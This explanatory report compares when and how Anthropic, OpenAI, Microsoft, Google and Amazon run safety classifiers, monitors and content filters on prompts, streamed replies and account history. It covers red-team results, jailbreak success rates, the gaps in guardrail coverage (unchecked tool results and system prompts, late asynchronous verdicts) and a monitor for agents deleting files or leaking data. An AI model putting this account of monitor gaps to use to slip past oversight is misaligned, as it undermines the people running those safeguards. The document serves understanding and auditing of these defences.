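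When two separate classifiers check the prompt and the reply, neither processes the whole exchange, so they can miss a reply that looks harmless by itself but is harmful as an answer to a particular question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes, each time in the context of the prompt. One such classifier could produce both the pre-output and the mid-stream refusals that Anthropic documents for Fable.

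Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, paid people to attack each version, a practice called red-teaming. Participants looked for a single strategy that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack succeeded on a question if it drew out at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The researchers counted it as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight.

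| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Relative computing cost | Refusal rate on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Per query, testers broke the exchange classifier about half as often as the older pair, but the counts are small. At the older pair's rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and chance alone would produce two or fewer roughly one time in five. The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the pair and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because the classifier provides most of the protection. The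 time that attacks took is some further evidence that the exchange classifier is harder to break. Testers found four attacks on the older pair that worked on all eight questions, after 27 hours on average by their own estimates, and one such attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

### The two-stage cascade

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues added a first classifier that uses less compute. It screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the exchange classifier, which decides whether to block them. The first classifier can tolerate more false alarms because they send harmless questions for a second check without blocking them.

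In this version about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The cascade, more efficient software and newer underlying models together cut the computation required by a factor of 5.4. The vulnerability rate was almost identical to the exchange classifier's, although the researchers had changed the questions and the payments to testers between the two tests. Nobody in the paid programme found an attack that worked on all eight questions, but expert testers outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

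### How the linear probe works

The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe reuses them. It multiplies each activation at token t, written ψ(t), by a learned weight, adds the results together with a constant, b, and gets a score:

z(t) = W · ψ(t) + b

A standard function then turns the score into an estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that the exchange is harmful:

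p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(t)))

The probe doesn't need a second language model to read the text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for one open model, a probe would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier would take about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

A single alarming word could set off a probe that judged each token alone. In training, the researchers therefore averaged the scores over a window of 16 tokens:

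average(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16

Suppose the word "chloramine" in the student's answer scores 8 and the 15 tokens before it score −2 each (invented figures). The word alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average score over all 16 tokens is (8 − 30) / 16, or about −1.4, which gives 20%. For the probe to flag the text, scores have to stay high over a run of tokens. In use, the probe takes a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, so that the server has to store only one number between tokens.

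Training a probe on unfinished replies is also difficult because each training example has one label for the entire exchange. Two replies might both begin "Bleach and ammonia react to form", with one turning into a recipe and the other into a warning. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate for the shared opening, even though it is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. The probe could then rate the opening as harmless and flag harm only after the replies diverged. The same weighting heavily penalised confident false alarms in harmless replies.

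On about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges, the probe stopped almost as many attacks as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is bad news for a chemistry student. The second stage exists partly to correct such mistakes. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system consults the Haiku-based classifier and combines the two:

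final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe score is 2 and the classifier score is −3 (again invented), the combined score is −0.25. This corresponds to a 44% chance of harm, compared with 88% from the probe score alone.

### What shadow deployment measured

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic.

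This was a shadow deployment, in which a new system scores live traffic without controlling what users see. The 0.05% is therefore the share of requests that the system would have refused.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the first generation. The comparison is shaky because the 0.38% was the statistically insignificant increase in refusals from the 5,000 conversations. When they rebuilt the older pair of classifiers for the new study, the pair refused 0.073% of production traffic. The final system refused about a third less than that, but more than the two versions just before it. Its clearest advantage is that it uses less than a twentieth of the computing power the older pair needs.

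Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, is less precise on these points. It describes the test as "one month of deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic", omitting the word "shadow", and presents the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, although the researchers defined it as the share of all queries. The summary also projects roughly 1% extra computation "if applied" to Opus 4.0 traffic.

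### What Anthropic says is live

In March 2026, Anthropic confirmed that Constitutional Classifiers monitored Sonnet 4.5's inputs and outputs on the API, but only for CBRN content. It didn't specify which generation of the classifiers it used. The description fits both separate input and output classifiers and a single exchange classifier, since either design covers both sides of the conversation.

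Anthropic confirmed in August that Fable 5's live biology classifier is trained using a constitution, but that doesn't establish whether the classifier reads text or activations, or whether one stage or two makes the decision. Understanding AI reported in June, after reading Anthropic's two main papers on the subject, that the company had rolled out its upgraded system earlier in the year. This is plausible because the new system used less compute and had passed a month of testing on real traffic, but it is an outsider's interpretation. Anthropic's own statements about Fable don't name the exchange classifier, the cascade or the probe.

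### Reminders that a classifier can trigger

Besides blocking, a classifier can lead Anthropic to send the model a reminder or warning. The system prompt for the Claude apps, published in English in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), says Anthropic may send these "when a classifier fires or another condition is met". It lists six: image_reminder, cyber_warning, system_warning, ethics_reminder, ip_reminder and long_conversation_reminder. Anthropic appends the last of these to the user's message to help the model keep to its instructions in long conversations.

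The April prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, gives a more specific condition for the reminder, that "the person's message has triggered a classifier". This describes an input check. The Fable 5.1 wording no longer mentions the message, so the trigger could also be a classifier that scored an earlier reply. In either case, the reminder has to reach the model before the model writes the part of the reply it is meant to influence.

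This arrangement combines a classifier with an instruction. If the bleach question set off a warning, the classifier would add text to what the model reads, without blocking anything. The model might then answer more cautiously or decline in its own words, and the student would see ordinary prose. Counting "refusal" labels in API responses would miss this route, because the published prompts apply to the apps and not to the API.

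The prompts confirm that Anthropic has built such reminders, but they don't show how often it sends them or what most of them contain. The published text is also incomplete. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search off, and uses unpublished versions in other chats. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, reports that Fable 5.1's output described rules for ending abusive conversations that aren't in the published prompt, and attributed them to extra instructions added for particular features. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but this one agrees with Anthropic's statement that other versions exist.

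### A further check after each reply

Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had Claude assess conversations immediately after it replies. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The system adds a short instruction to the end of the conversation, and the same model responds with a brief report. The report covers whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute, because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more tokens.

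According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the system flags conversations for offline review without blocking anything, and users don't see its reports. It runs on a large portion of Claude's traffic and is available on every Claude model since Fable 5. A student who asked about bleach could therefore read the whole answer while Claude wrote an unseen report on the conversation.

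On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't reflect harm that both systems miss. The false-positive rate suggests why Anthropic uses the method for review. A rate of 1% would be high for a filter that blocks, since the system in the shadow deployment flagged only 0.05% of requests, a figure that includes correct flags.

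## When does OpenAI say its checks run?

OpenAI describes its checks in developer guides, user help articles, and system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models). Several explain what a user sees when a check interrupts a reply, but they are less clear about whether the model has already written anything by then.

### The delay before a streamed reply

With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI added checks to its API that are aimed mainly at hazardous biology and chemistry. It tells developers, "We classify requests to GPT-5 into risk thresholds," but doesn't specify in that sentence when the classification happens. A classifier could rate the student's bleach question before GPT-5 answers it or an hour later. OpenAI ties the classification only to a slow escalation from warnings to loss of access, which would work with either timing.

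Delayed streaming is a separate measure, which OpenAI calls an "initial, lower-consequence intervention". The additional checks run "before returning the full response". Read literally, this describes buffered output, where GPT-5 has already written its whole answer. But OpenAI also writes in the same guide that "the request stops" when a check fails, which sounds more like GPT-5 never wrote an answer. "Full response" might also just mean a normal reply rather than an error. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the model is writing during the wait.

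The delay applies only to users whom OpenAI already suspects. A tester who isn't under suspicion might never trigger it, so a fast reply to that tester doesn't rule out the check.

The guide has no date. Its sample code uses GPT-6.1 Terra, but its text refers to GPT-5, a much older model, so it's unclear whether the same process covers the GPT-6 models.

### How safety identifiers bring in a user's history

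The company behind the algebra tutor sends every student's messages through one OpenAI account. If one student asks for help with a poisoning, OpenAI can trace the request to the company but not to the student. To make individual users traceable, the developer can attach a safety identifier, a string of characters unique to each user, to every request. OpenAI recommends a hash of the username or email address. For visitors who haven't logged in, developers can use a session ID.

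The same email address always produces the same hash, so OpenAI can link a user's questions over time without learning who the user is. Developers don't have to send these identifiers, but without them OpenAI may have to restrict the developer's whole company.

If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has violated its policies, it blocks that user's identifier completely. Every later GPT-5 request with that identifier gets an "identifier blocked" error, and OpenAI says it cannot currently undo the block for an individual identifier. A blocked student would get the error even for a question about a wine stain, since the identifier alone triggers it and no classifier needs to read the question.

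An account's history can also affect checks in subtler ways. OpenAI says in its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 that it may add monitoring to a risky account or move the account to a "more restrictive blocking configuration". OpenAI has also expanded the context its monitoring systems use to catch hacking by high-risk users of GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI doesn't explain how the restrictive configuration works, but one simple version would make the classifier's threshold depend on the user's history, h:

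block if c > t(h)

The bleach question, with its invented score of 0.74, would pass for a student whose threshold was 0.8 and fail for one whose threshold was 0.5. Someone who compared the two results without knowing that the accounts had different thresholds might think the classifier was inconsistent, even though it gave the question the same score both times.

### Cybersecurity checks on the API

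OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, which tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. API models that it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity have additional automated safeguards. OpenAI's cybersecurity guide lists GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. The safeguards also apply to models that aren't cybersecurity specialists, since OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical and GPT-6 Sol and Luna as High.

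The timing of OpenAI's checks depends partly on whether it keeps the customer's data. For most organisations, the guide says OpenAI may temporarily revoke access once suspicious traffic accumulates past a threshold, and further requests then return an error with the code "cyber_policy". If the developer sends safety identifiers, OpenAI can limit the revocation to one user, after human review and warnings.

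OpenAI adds a check on each request from customers with Zero Data Retention, whose prompts and replies it doesn't store. A suspicious request can return the same "cyber_policy" error, which in a streamed reply can arrive "in the midst of other streaming events". OpenAI doesn't say why it treats these customers differently. A likely reason is that it can't review conversations it hasn't stored, so it has to act while the request is being processed.

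Both situations use the same code, so a developer who receives "cyber_policy" can't tell from it whether the current request or last week's traffic caused the error. The seven-day period is also easy to misread. In the GPT-5 guide, it is roughly how long high-risk requests can continue before an organisation loses access, but in the cybersecurity guide it appears to be how long the restriction lasts, since OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need access back sooner.

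OpenAI also warns that its API safeguards differ from those in Codex, so a test of Codex can't show how the API handles the same request, even when both use the same model.

### Additional checks in Codex and ChatGPT

In June 2026 OpenAI published a help article on the extra checks that GPT-5.6 users might encounter in Codex and the API. The checks applied to the Sol and Terra models but not to Luna, the fastest and least capable of the three. OpenAI listed two triggers: the content of the "current request or response" and the account's recent history of risky requests.

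The words "or response" mean that a response can trigger the extra check, so the model must have written at least part of it by then. When account history is the trigger, OpenAI could decide to run the check before the model writes anything.

Users see the same notice in both cases. It begins "This request requires additional safety checks", even if the cause is an account's earlier activity and the request is about something unrelated, such as wine stains. Some models and app versions showed an older message, "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", from which users could at least tell that their history was involved.

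In Codex, a button may let the user retry the request with Luna. OpenAI says this control will not silently change the model. Anthropic's apps, by contrast, switch models automatically by default and label the answer. API customers may wait longer, and the article describes no equivalent notice for them.

OpenAI shortened the article after GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT. In *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, which covers ChatGPT, Codex and the API together, OpenAI says a check "may run before a response is returned". A safe response then "continues", which suggests the model had already started it, but "returned" would fit an input check equally well.

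The current, shorter article omits the affected models, the triggers and the account-level checks. In June, OpenAI said that these checks could apply across ChatGPT and Codex once GPT-5.6 was available in both. A student's coding work could then have slowed the answer to a chemistry question. OpenAI may still link the two products in this way, but the article no longer mentions it.

### The two-level monitor

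OpenAI gives more detail about its real-time checks in its system cards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) set out the basic design in July of that year. ChatGPT agent could browse the web and run code for its users, and it was the first release for which OpenAI switched on its safeguards for High biological and chemical capability. The monitor has two levels:

1. A fast topical classifier decides whether the content is related to biology. If so, it passes the content on.
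2. A reasoning model decides where the generated reply falls in a list of biological threats and whether the user can safely see it.

Anthropic's cascade is similar, but its first stage estimates harm, while OpenAI's first stage only identifies the subject. An ordinary biology question could therefore reach OpenAI's second stage without looking suspicious. There, the reasoning model distinguishes among general scientific explanations, detailed laboratory help, and assistance with weapons.

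The second level is an output check that runs before delivery, because it classifies a generated reply and decides whether to show it to the user. OpenAI also says the system blocks unsafe prompts and scans user messages, external tool calls and the final output. But it describes the reasoning model's decision only for generated replies, and doesn't explain how the system handles a dangerous prompt before there is a reply.

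FAR.AI, a research group that spent 40 hours testing the agent, reported that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring "during the reasoning and tool-use process". This suggests a check also covered the model's private reasoning, which is not on OpenAI's list of scanned material.

OpenAI published test results for each level. It set the topical classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related content. In testing, the classifier caught 96.0%, and 73.7% of the content it flagged was about biology. As in Anthropic's cascade, a false alarm at this level only leads to a second check.

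The reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in its test, and 64.7% of its flags were correct. A mistaken flag at this level can block a legitimate answer. OpenAI built the test from borderline cases and from attacks that an earlier version had missed, so the monitor should make fewer errors on everyday biology questions. OpenAI says it deliberately accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous content.

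### From biology to cybersecurity

In August 2025, OpenAI extended the same design to all traffic for GPT-5's reasoning models, gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI didn't mention GPT-5's chat model when describing this coverage.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the first general-purpose model with OpenAI's safeguards for High cybersecurity capability, in both ChatGPT and the API. By GPT-5.6, the two-level monitor covered biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and OpenAI said that it scanned messages in "all conversations" with the three models. The reasoning monitor doesn't necessarily check every message, though. The topical classifier shouldn't pass it a conversation about the French Revolution, and might not pass it a hateful message either, because hate isn't one of the monitored subjects.

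The GPT-5.6 card also contains OpenAI's best published evidence that it judges prompts as well as replies. It gives the share of high-risk examples that the combined system caught:

| Subject | Prompts | Replies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

OpenAI doesn't define "overall". If it counts exchanges where the system flagged the prompt, the reply or both, and if all the figures cover the same exchanges, then checking prompts as well as replies raised the share caught by 5.1 percentage points in biology but only 0.8 in cybersecurity.

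Together, the two checks missed 5.2% of the biology examples and 19.4% of the cybersecurity ones. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would have missed only about 1.3% (0.123 × 0.103) and 5.1%. In cybersecurity, nearly every exchange that the reply check missed had also got past the prompt check. Running checks at two points may therefore add less protection than it appears to. The examples were hard by design, and the card doesn't report how often the system flagged harmless messages, so these figures can't show how often ordinary users will see a block.

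OpenAI's attack tests are more direct evidence that the system blocks in real time. Its automated testers found a jailbreak that, with blocking turned off, let the model solve 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. With the original safeguards on, the model solved 10.0% using the same jailbreak, and after further changes it solved none. The last result applies only to that jailbreak, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which had special access to the safeguards, found other broadly effective cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours.

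### Pausing a reply partway through

With GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, OpenAI introduced activation classifiers, which read the model's internal activations, as Anthropic's probe does. OpenAI describes the following sequence for "higher risk use cases":

1. The classifier looks for patterns suggesting that the model "may be about to generate harmful content".
2. If it finds one, the system pauses streaming to the user.
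3. A separate check decides whether the content is in fact harmful.
4. The system then blocks generation or resumes the stream.

This is OpenAI's clearest public account of a check that runs during generation. A stream can only "resume" if it has begun, so the student might read two sentences about bleach, wait, and then either get the rest of the answer or find it blocked. OpenAI doesn't explain what happens to text already on the screen, or whether the model keeps generating text during the pause.

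A pause could also come before the first visible word, because models produce activations while they read a prompt and write private reasoning, and OpenAI doesn't limit the classifiers to the visible reply. The developer would then see a delay much like the one described in the GPT-5 guide, though OpenAI doesn't connect the two.

The link to the Codex notices is stronger. The activation classifiers and the additional checks described in the June help article cover the same two GPT-5.6 models, and both pause a reply before continuing or blocking it. So users probably see the notice about "additional safety checks" when an activation classifier pauses the stream, at least some of the time.

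OpenAI kept this system for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI says GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, so Luna probably still lacked activation classifiers at launch. That may have changed, since *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of its system cards, lists October updates for Sol and Luna. It also lists an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with safeguards in place. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. These results combine full blocks with evasive answers written by the model, so readers can't tell from them how much of the change came from the monitors.

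### A monitor for the model's own actions

Astra has another monitor that checks for misbehaviour by the model. It reads Astra's private reasoning and actions, along with the conversation's inputs and outputs, to find steps the user didn't intend, such as deleting files or sending out sensitive data. OpenAI says the monitor runs asynchronously and can pause or end the conversation if it detects a serious problem, but acknowledges that harm can occur before it steps in.

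Its reach depends on how the developer connects to Astra:

| Product or interface | What the monitor can do |
|---|---|
| Codex and ChatGPT | Pause or end a conversation; users can sometimes review the problem and resume |
| Responses API, with persistent reasoning or a WebSocket connection | Pause or end a conversation, which may not be resumable |
| Responses API, with neither | Send an alert, but not pause the conversation automatically |
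| Chat Completions API | Nothing, because OpenAI doesn't apply the monitor there |

A WebSocket is a connection that stays open between messages. The Responses and Chat Completions APIs are two ways for software to call the model. OpenAI excludes Chat Completions because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there. If Astra stopped halfway through a task in one API but finished it in the other, an auditor might wrongly blame a filter on the user's request.

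### What OpenAI says about moderation in ChatGPT

The two-level monitors cover a few severe risks. ChatGPT has broader moderation tools for the rest of its usage policies. In *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, OpenAI says it uses "an internal version of our /moderations API" on prompts, completions (the model's replies) and uploads. This confirms that ChatGPT's moderation is connected to the public moderation endpoint, but OpenAI doesn't specify how the internal version differs.

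When OpenAI detects a problem, it typically warns the user or blocks the model "from responding to your prompt". The tool also examines completions, which the model has already written, even though blocking a response sounds like an input check. OpenAI may also stop users from sharing a chat that contains a problematic prompt or completion, which it could do long after the user has read the reply. It doesn't say which of these consequences follows from a flagged reply, or whether the check must finish before the reply appears.

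OpenAI's developer Playground, a web page for trying out models, has a more clearly defined output check. *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* says that OpenAI's moderation system automatically checks generated text. Developers can click a thumbs-down icon beside the warning on any output they think was wrongly flagged. The check adds a warning but doesn't necessarily hide the output, so showing that ChatGPT has an output check wouldn't by itself show that the check can block text.

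In its 2024 account of content moderation, OpenAI also reported scanning all images and videos uploaded to its consumer services for child sexual abuse material. It temporarily removed anything its classifiers flagged and had a person review it. The scan checks user input, but OpenAI didn't specify whether it had to finish before the model could read the file.

OpenAI's broader statements add little about timing. In October 2025, OpenAI said that its classifiers assess text, images and audio "in real time", but didn't specify whether this meant users' messages, replies or both. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and human review. Its examples of enforcement include warnings and account restrictions, but not stopping a reply in progress, which OpenAI's system cards do describe. ChatGPT can route some sensitive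 conversations to a different model, so a change in the answer doesn't always mean that a moderation check has blocked something.

### OpenAI's claims compared

| Claim | Product | Date | Stage of the check | What OpenAI leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It classifies requests into risk thresholds | API, GPT-5 | Undated; began with GPT-5 in August 2025 | Apparently input | When the classifier runs, and whether newer models are covered |
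| Additional checks can delay a stream, and no tokens appear if they fail | API | Undated | Before delivery | Whether the model has already written the reply |
| A blocked safety identifier gets an error on every later request | API, GPT-5 | Undated | Account history | What counts as a high-confidence violation |
| A "cyber_policy" error can arrive mid-stream | API, customers with Zero Data Retention | Undated; names GPT-6 Cyber | During streaming | Whether the check reads the prompt, the reply or both |
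| The request, the response or recent activity can trigger more checks | Codex and API, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | June 2026 | Input, output or account history | Which trigger caused a particular notice |
| An additional check may run before a response is returned | ChatGPT, Codex and API | Undated; after GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT | Before delivery | The triggers, the models and any link between products |
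| A two-level monitor scans user messages, tool calls and final output | ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 reasoning models | July and August 2025 | Input, tool use and output | How it blocks a prompt that has no reply yet |
| Activation classifiers can pause a stream | GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, GPT-6 Astra | July and September 2026 | During generation | Which uses count as higher risk, and what happens to text already shown |
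| A misalignment monitor can pause or end a conversation | Codex, ChatGPT and Responses API, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Alongside the agent's work | How far it can lag behind the agent |
| An internal moderation tool checks prompts, completions and uploads | ChatGPT | Undated | Input and output | Whether it holds a reply back until the check finishes |

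## What do other vendors and cloud hosts document?

The company behind the algebra tutor could also rent its model from a cloud host such as Google, Microsoft or Amazon, which can put its own filters around the model. All three document those filters, including the names of the fields that report a block.

### What runs if the customer changes nothing

By default, Microsoft runs both the prompt and the reply through a set of classifiers. It assigns every model a standard guardrail unless the customer picks another. Customers can adjust the filters, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn one off or have it label content without blocking it.

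By contrast, the Gemini API's adjustable filters are all off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, according to Google's *Safety settings*. The filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. Google leaves them off because it considers the models themselves safe enough for most uses. Customers can't turn off the API's fixed protections against "core harms", such as content that endangers children.

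On Amazon Bedrock, Guardrails runs only if the customer creates a guardrail and names it in the request. The customer also chooses separate actions for prompts and replies. If a developer sent the student's bleach question to all three hosts with default settings, only Microsoft's would run a general content filter on it.

The hosts also differ in whether a filter can change without the customer changing anything. AWS periodically updates the models behind Guardrails and applies the updates automatically. On its cloud platform, Google doesn't update the adjustable filter for a model version it has already released, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. An auditor who repeats a test on Bedrock six months later may therefore be testing a different classifier, even if the customer's guardrail is the same.

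### Which field reports a block

Google's cloud platform, now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, reports blocked prompts and blocked replies in different places. If a filter blocks the prompt, a field called promptFeedback contains a blockReason, and Google returns no reply field. If a filter blocks the reply, the reply field is present but has no text, and a finishReason gives the cause. SAFETY means that one of the adjustable filters blocked the reply, and RECITATION means that the model may have been reciting existing material. PROHIBITED_CONTENT can appear in either place, so the developer has to check which field contains it.

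Google describes this platform's adjustable filters only as checks on replies. Google can block a prompt for prohibited content, usually child sexual abuse material, or for an unspecified or "other" reason. So even with the dangerous-content filter on, the bleach question should normally reach the model, and the filter would check the answer.

Token counts are a poor guide to whether a filter blocked the prompt or the reply. The usage record in Google's example of a blocked prompt lists 7 prompt tokens and 7 tokens in total, and the one in its example of a blocked reply lists 38 and 38. Neither record includes any output tokens, although the finishReason in the second example indicates that the filter flagged a response.

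The Gemini API's newer interface, Interactions, makes it harder to tell whether a filter blocked the input or the reply. Google returns an error with code 400 in both cases and names one of four causes. Three of them (jailbreak, prohibited_content and blocklist) always refer to the input, but the fourth, safety, can refer to either. In its sample message for safety, Google tells the developer to "modify your input and retry", which would be misleading if the filter had blocked the reply. With the older method, generateContent, Google reported input and reply blocks separately, as its cloud platform does. A company that moves the algebra tutor to the newer interface might no longer be able to tell whether the input or the reply caused a block.

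Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes separate filter results for the prompt (prompt_filter_results) and for each reply (content_filter_results). Both list a severity of safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, even when the customer has set a filter not to block. In Microsoft's sample, the filters block medium and high severity but not low, so the developer can see low-severity content that was let through as well as content that was blocked. A blocked prompt returns an error with code 400, while a blocked reply returns code 200 with the finish reason "content_filter".

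According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, the API returns the same stop reason, "guardrail_intervened", whether the guardrail blocked the user's message or the model's reply. It also returns this stop reason when the guardrail has only masked personal details, for instance by replacing a name with {NAME}, and the user still gets a usable answer. To find out which of these happened, the developer has to turn on the trace, which lists findings on the prompt under inputAssessment and findings on the reply under outputAssessments. With another Bedrock method, described in AWS's *Test your guardrail*, a streamed response includes the trace only in its last chunk.

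Customers write their own messages for blocked prompts and blocked replies. In AWS's example, a guardrail forbids heavy metal. A user who asks for a heavy metal playlist sees "Sorry, I can't answer questions about heavy metal music". If a user asks a harmless question and the model mentions the genre in its reply, the user sees a message saying that the model "generated an answer that mentioned heavy metal music". The user could tell from these messages which check had acted, but a company could just as easily use the same message for both.

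### How much of the request the filter reads

AWS's heavy metal example also shows how a developer can have a filter check just part of a request. The request contains an instruction ("Only answer with a list of songs.") and the user's request for a playlist, and the developer has tagged only the latter for checking. According to the trace, the guardrail covered 39 of the 72 characters, and the tagged sentence is 39 characters long.

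By default, the guardrail reads everything in the messages but ignores the system prompt unless the developer tags it. When the model uses tools, the guardrail also ignores the tool descriptions, the details the model sends to a tool, and the results that come back. If the bleach question led the assistant to fetch a manufacturer's safety sheet through a tool, this guardrail would check the question and the final answer but not the sheet. Microsoft's optional checks on tool calls and results cover part of that gap for agents.

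"Input screening" therefore means something different on each host. A developer who says Bedrock screens the tutor's inputs may be right, even though the guardrail never checks the system prompt or the documents the model retrieves.

### How asynchronous filtering works

Microsoft and AWS both hold streamed text back by default until a check has passed it, and both let customers release it early instead. Microsoft's streaming guide, in the mirrored copy from April 2026, includes recordings of two streams that used the early-release option. In the first, a user asks "What is color?" The events arrive in this order:

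1. Azure sends its results for the prompt, which is safe in all four categories.
2. It sends the reply a token at a time, without any results.
3. Partway through, it sends a message that contains no new text and rates characters 44 to 198 as safe.
4. The reply ends, with the finish reason "stop".
5. Azure sends a last message that rates characters 44 to 571 as safe.

Microsoft counts characters from the beginning of the prompt, so the reply doesn't start at character 0. The last verdict arrives after the reply has finished, so an app that closed the connection at "stop" would never receive it.

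Azure can rate the same text in several messages, and an early "safe" rating isn't final. In the second recording, the user asks for a Beatles song's lyrics. Azure sends the text, then rates characters 65 to 1,056 as safe for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The next message flags the same range as protected material and ends the stream. Presumably, the copyright filter took longer than the others, or the service reports its result separately.

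Developers can use a number called check_offset to see how much text Azure has fully moderated. In the second recording, it's still at 65 when the block arrives, so Azure had sent the whole 991-character passage before fully moderating any of the reply.

Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters, which helps more with long replies than with short ones. Suppose the student gets a 3,000-character answer and the filter flags a phrase at character 200. The stream could continue to about character 1,200. Microsoft recommends that the app then remove the text it has displayed. It suggests this mode for internal tools and creative writing, and the default mode for public chatbots in regulated industries. Text that the filter flags late may fall outside Microsoft's copyright commitment to its customers.

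AWS gives no such limit for its asynchronous mode. The 50-character interval for Bedrock agents sets how often the guardrail runs, but a check could still finish several hundred characters late. According to AWS, Bedrock agents don't stream their final response by default. Asynchronous mode can't mask personal details, probably because the server can't replace a name that has already reached the user's screen.

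Developers with slow apps have noticed the default mode's buffering without looking for it. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a toolkit used to build AI apps, describes Azure's streaming as slow and "in big chunks", and passes on users' advice to switch to the asynchronous filter. In *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a 2024 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer who switched reported that replies started arriving at "lightning speed". These are anecdotes, but they fit Microsoft's account of holding text back by default.

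### When two companies check one request

A host can also add a filter to a model that already has its maker's filters. Google's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier that Google runs on requests to every Anthropic model it hosts, in all supported regions. The classifier checks images users send for child sexual abuse material, but doesn't check the model's replies. Google describes it as separate from the filters that come with Anthropic's models.

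Suppose the student sends the question to a Claude model on Google's cloud, along with a photograph of the bleach bottle's warning label. Google's classifier checks the photograph. If Anthropic has equipped the model with classifiers, those may check the request too. Google doesn't specify which company's check comes first, or whether the two checks run at the same time.

Anthropic reports a block with the stop reason "refusal", while Google's classifier returns a promptFeedback field with a blockReason or, in a stream, cancels the request and sends a "vertex-block-event". Outside streams, Google's blocks arrive with HTTP status code 200, as Anthropic's do. Google's non-streaming example misspells the reason as PROHIBTED_CONTENT, while its streaming example correctly uses PROHIBITED_CONTENT. If the live service has the same typo, software that checks for the correct spelling would miss the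 block.

Bedrock customers can add another layer of screening by attaching a guardrail to any text or image model, and AWS's sample code attaches one to Meta's Llama 3. A block in such an app could come from AWS's filter, as configured by the customer, so it would not be evidence of how Meta screens messages in its own assistant. Similarly, an auditor who gets a block when using Claude on a cloud host needs to check the response fields before attributing the block to Anthropic.

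### Why an API setting may not apply in the chat app

Developer documentation is precise because developers write software that depends on it. The tutor's code has to show an apology, delete half an answer or try again, depending on what happened, and its owner needs to know what each outcome costs. A help page for a chat app only has to explain a notice that the user has already seen. Vendors may also prefer not to describe a filter in detail to people who want to evade it.

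Developers can also check much of what the hosts tell them. A Bedrock customer can switch on the trace, send a message and see which policy it triggered. Someone using Copilot or the Gemini app can't do that through the chat window.

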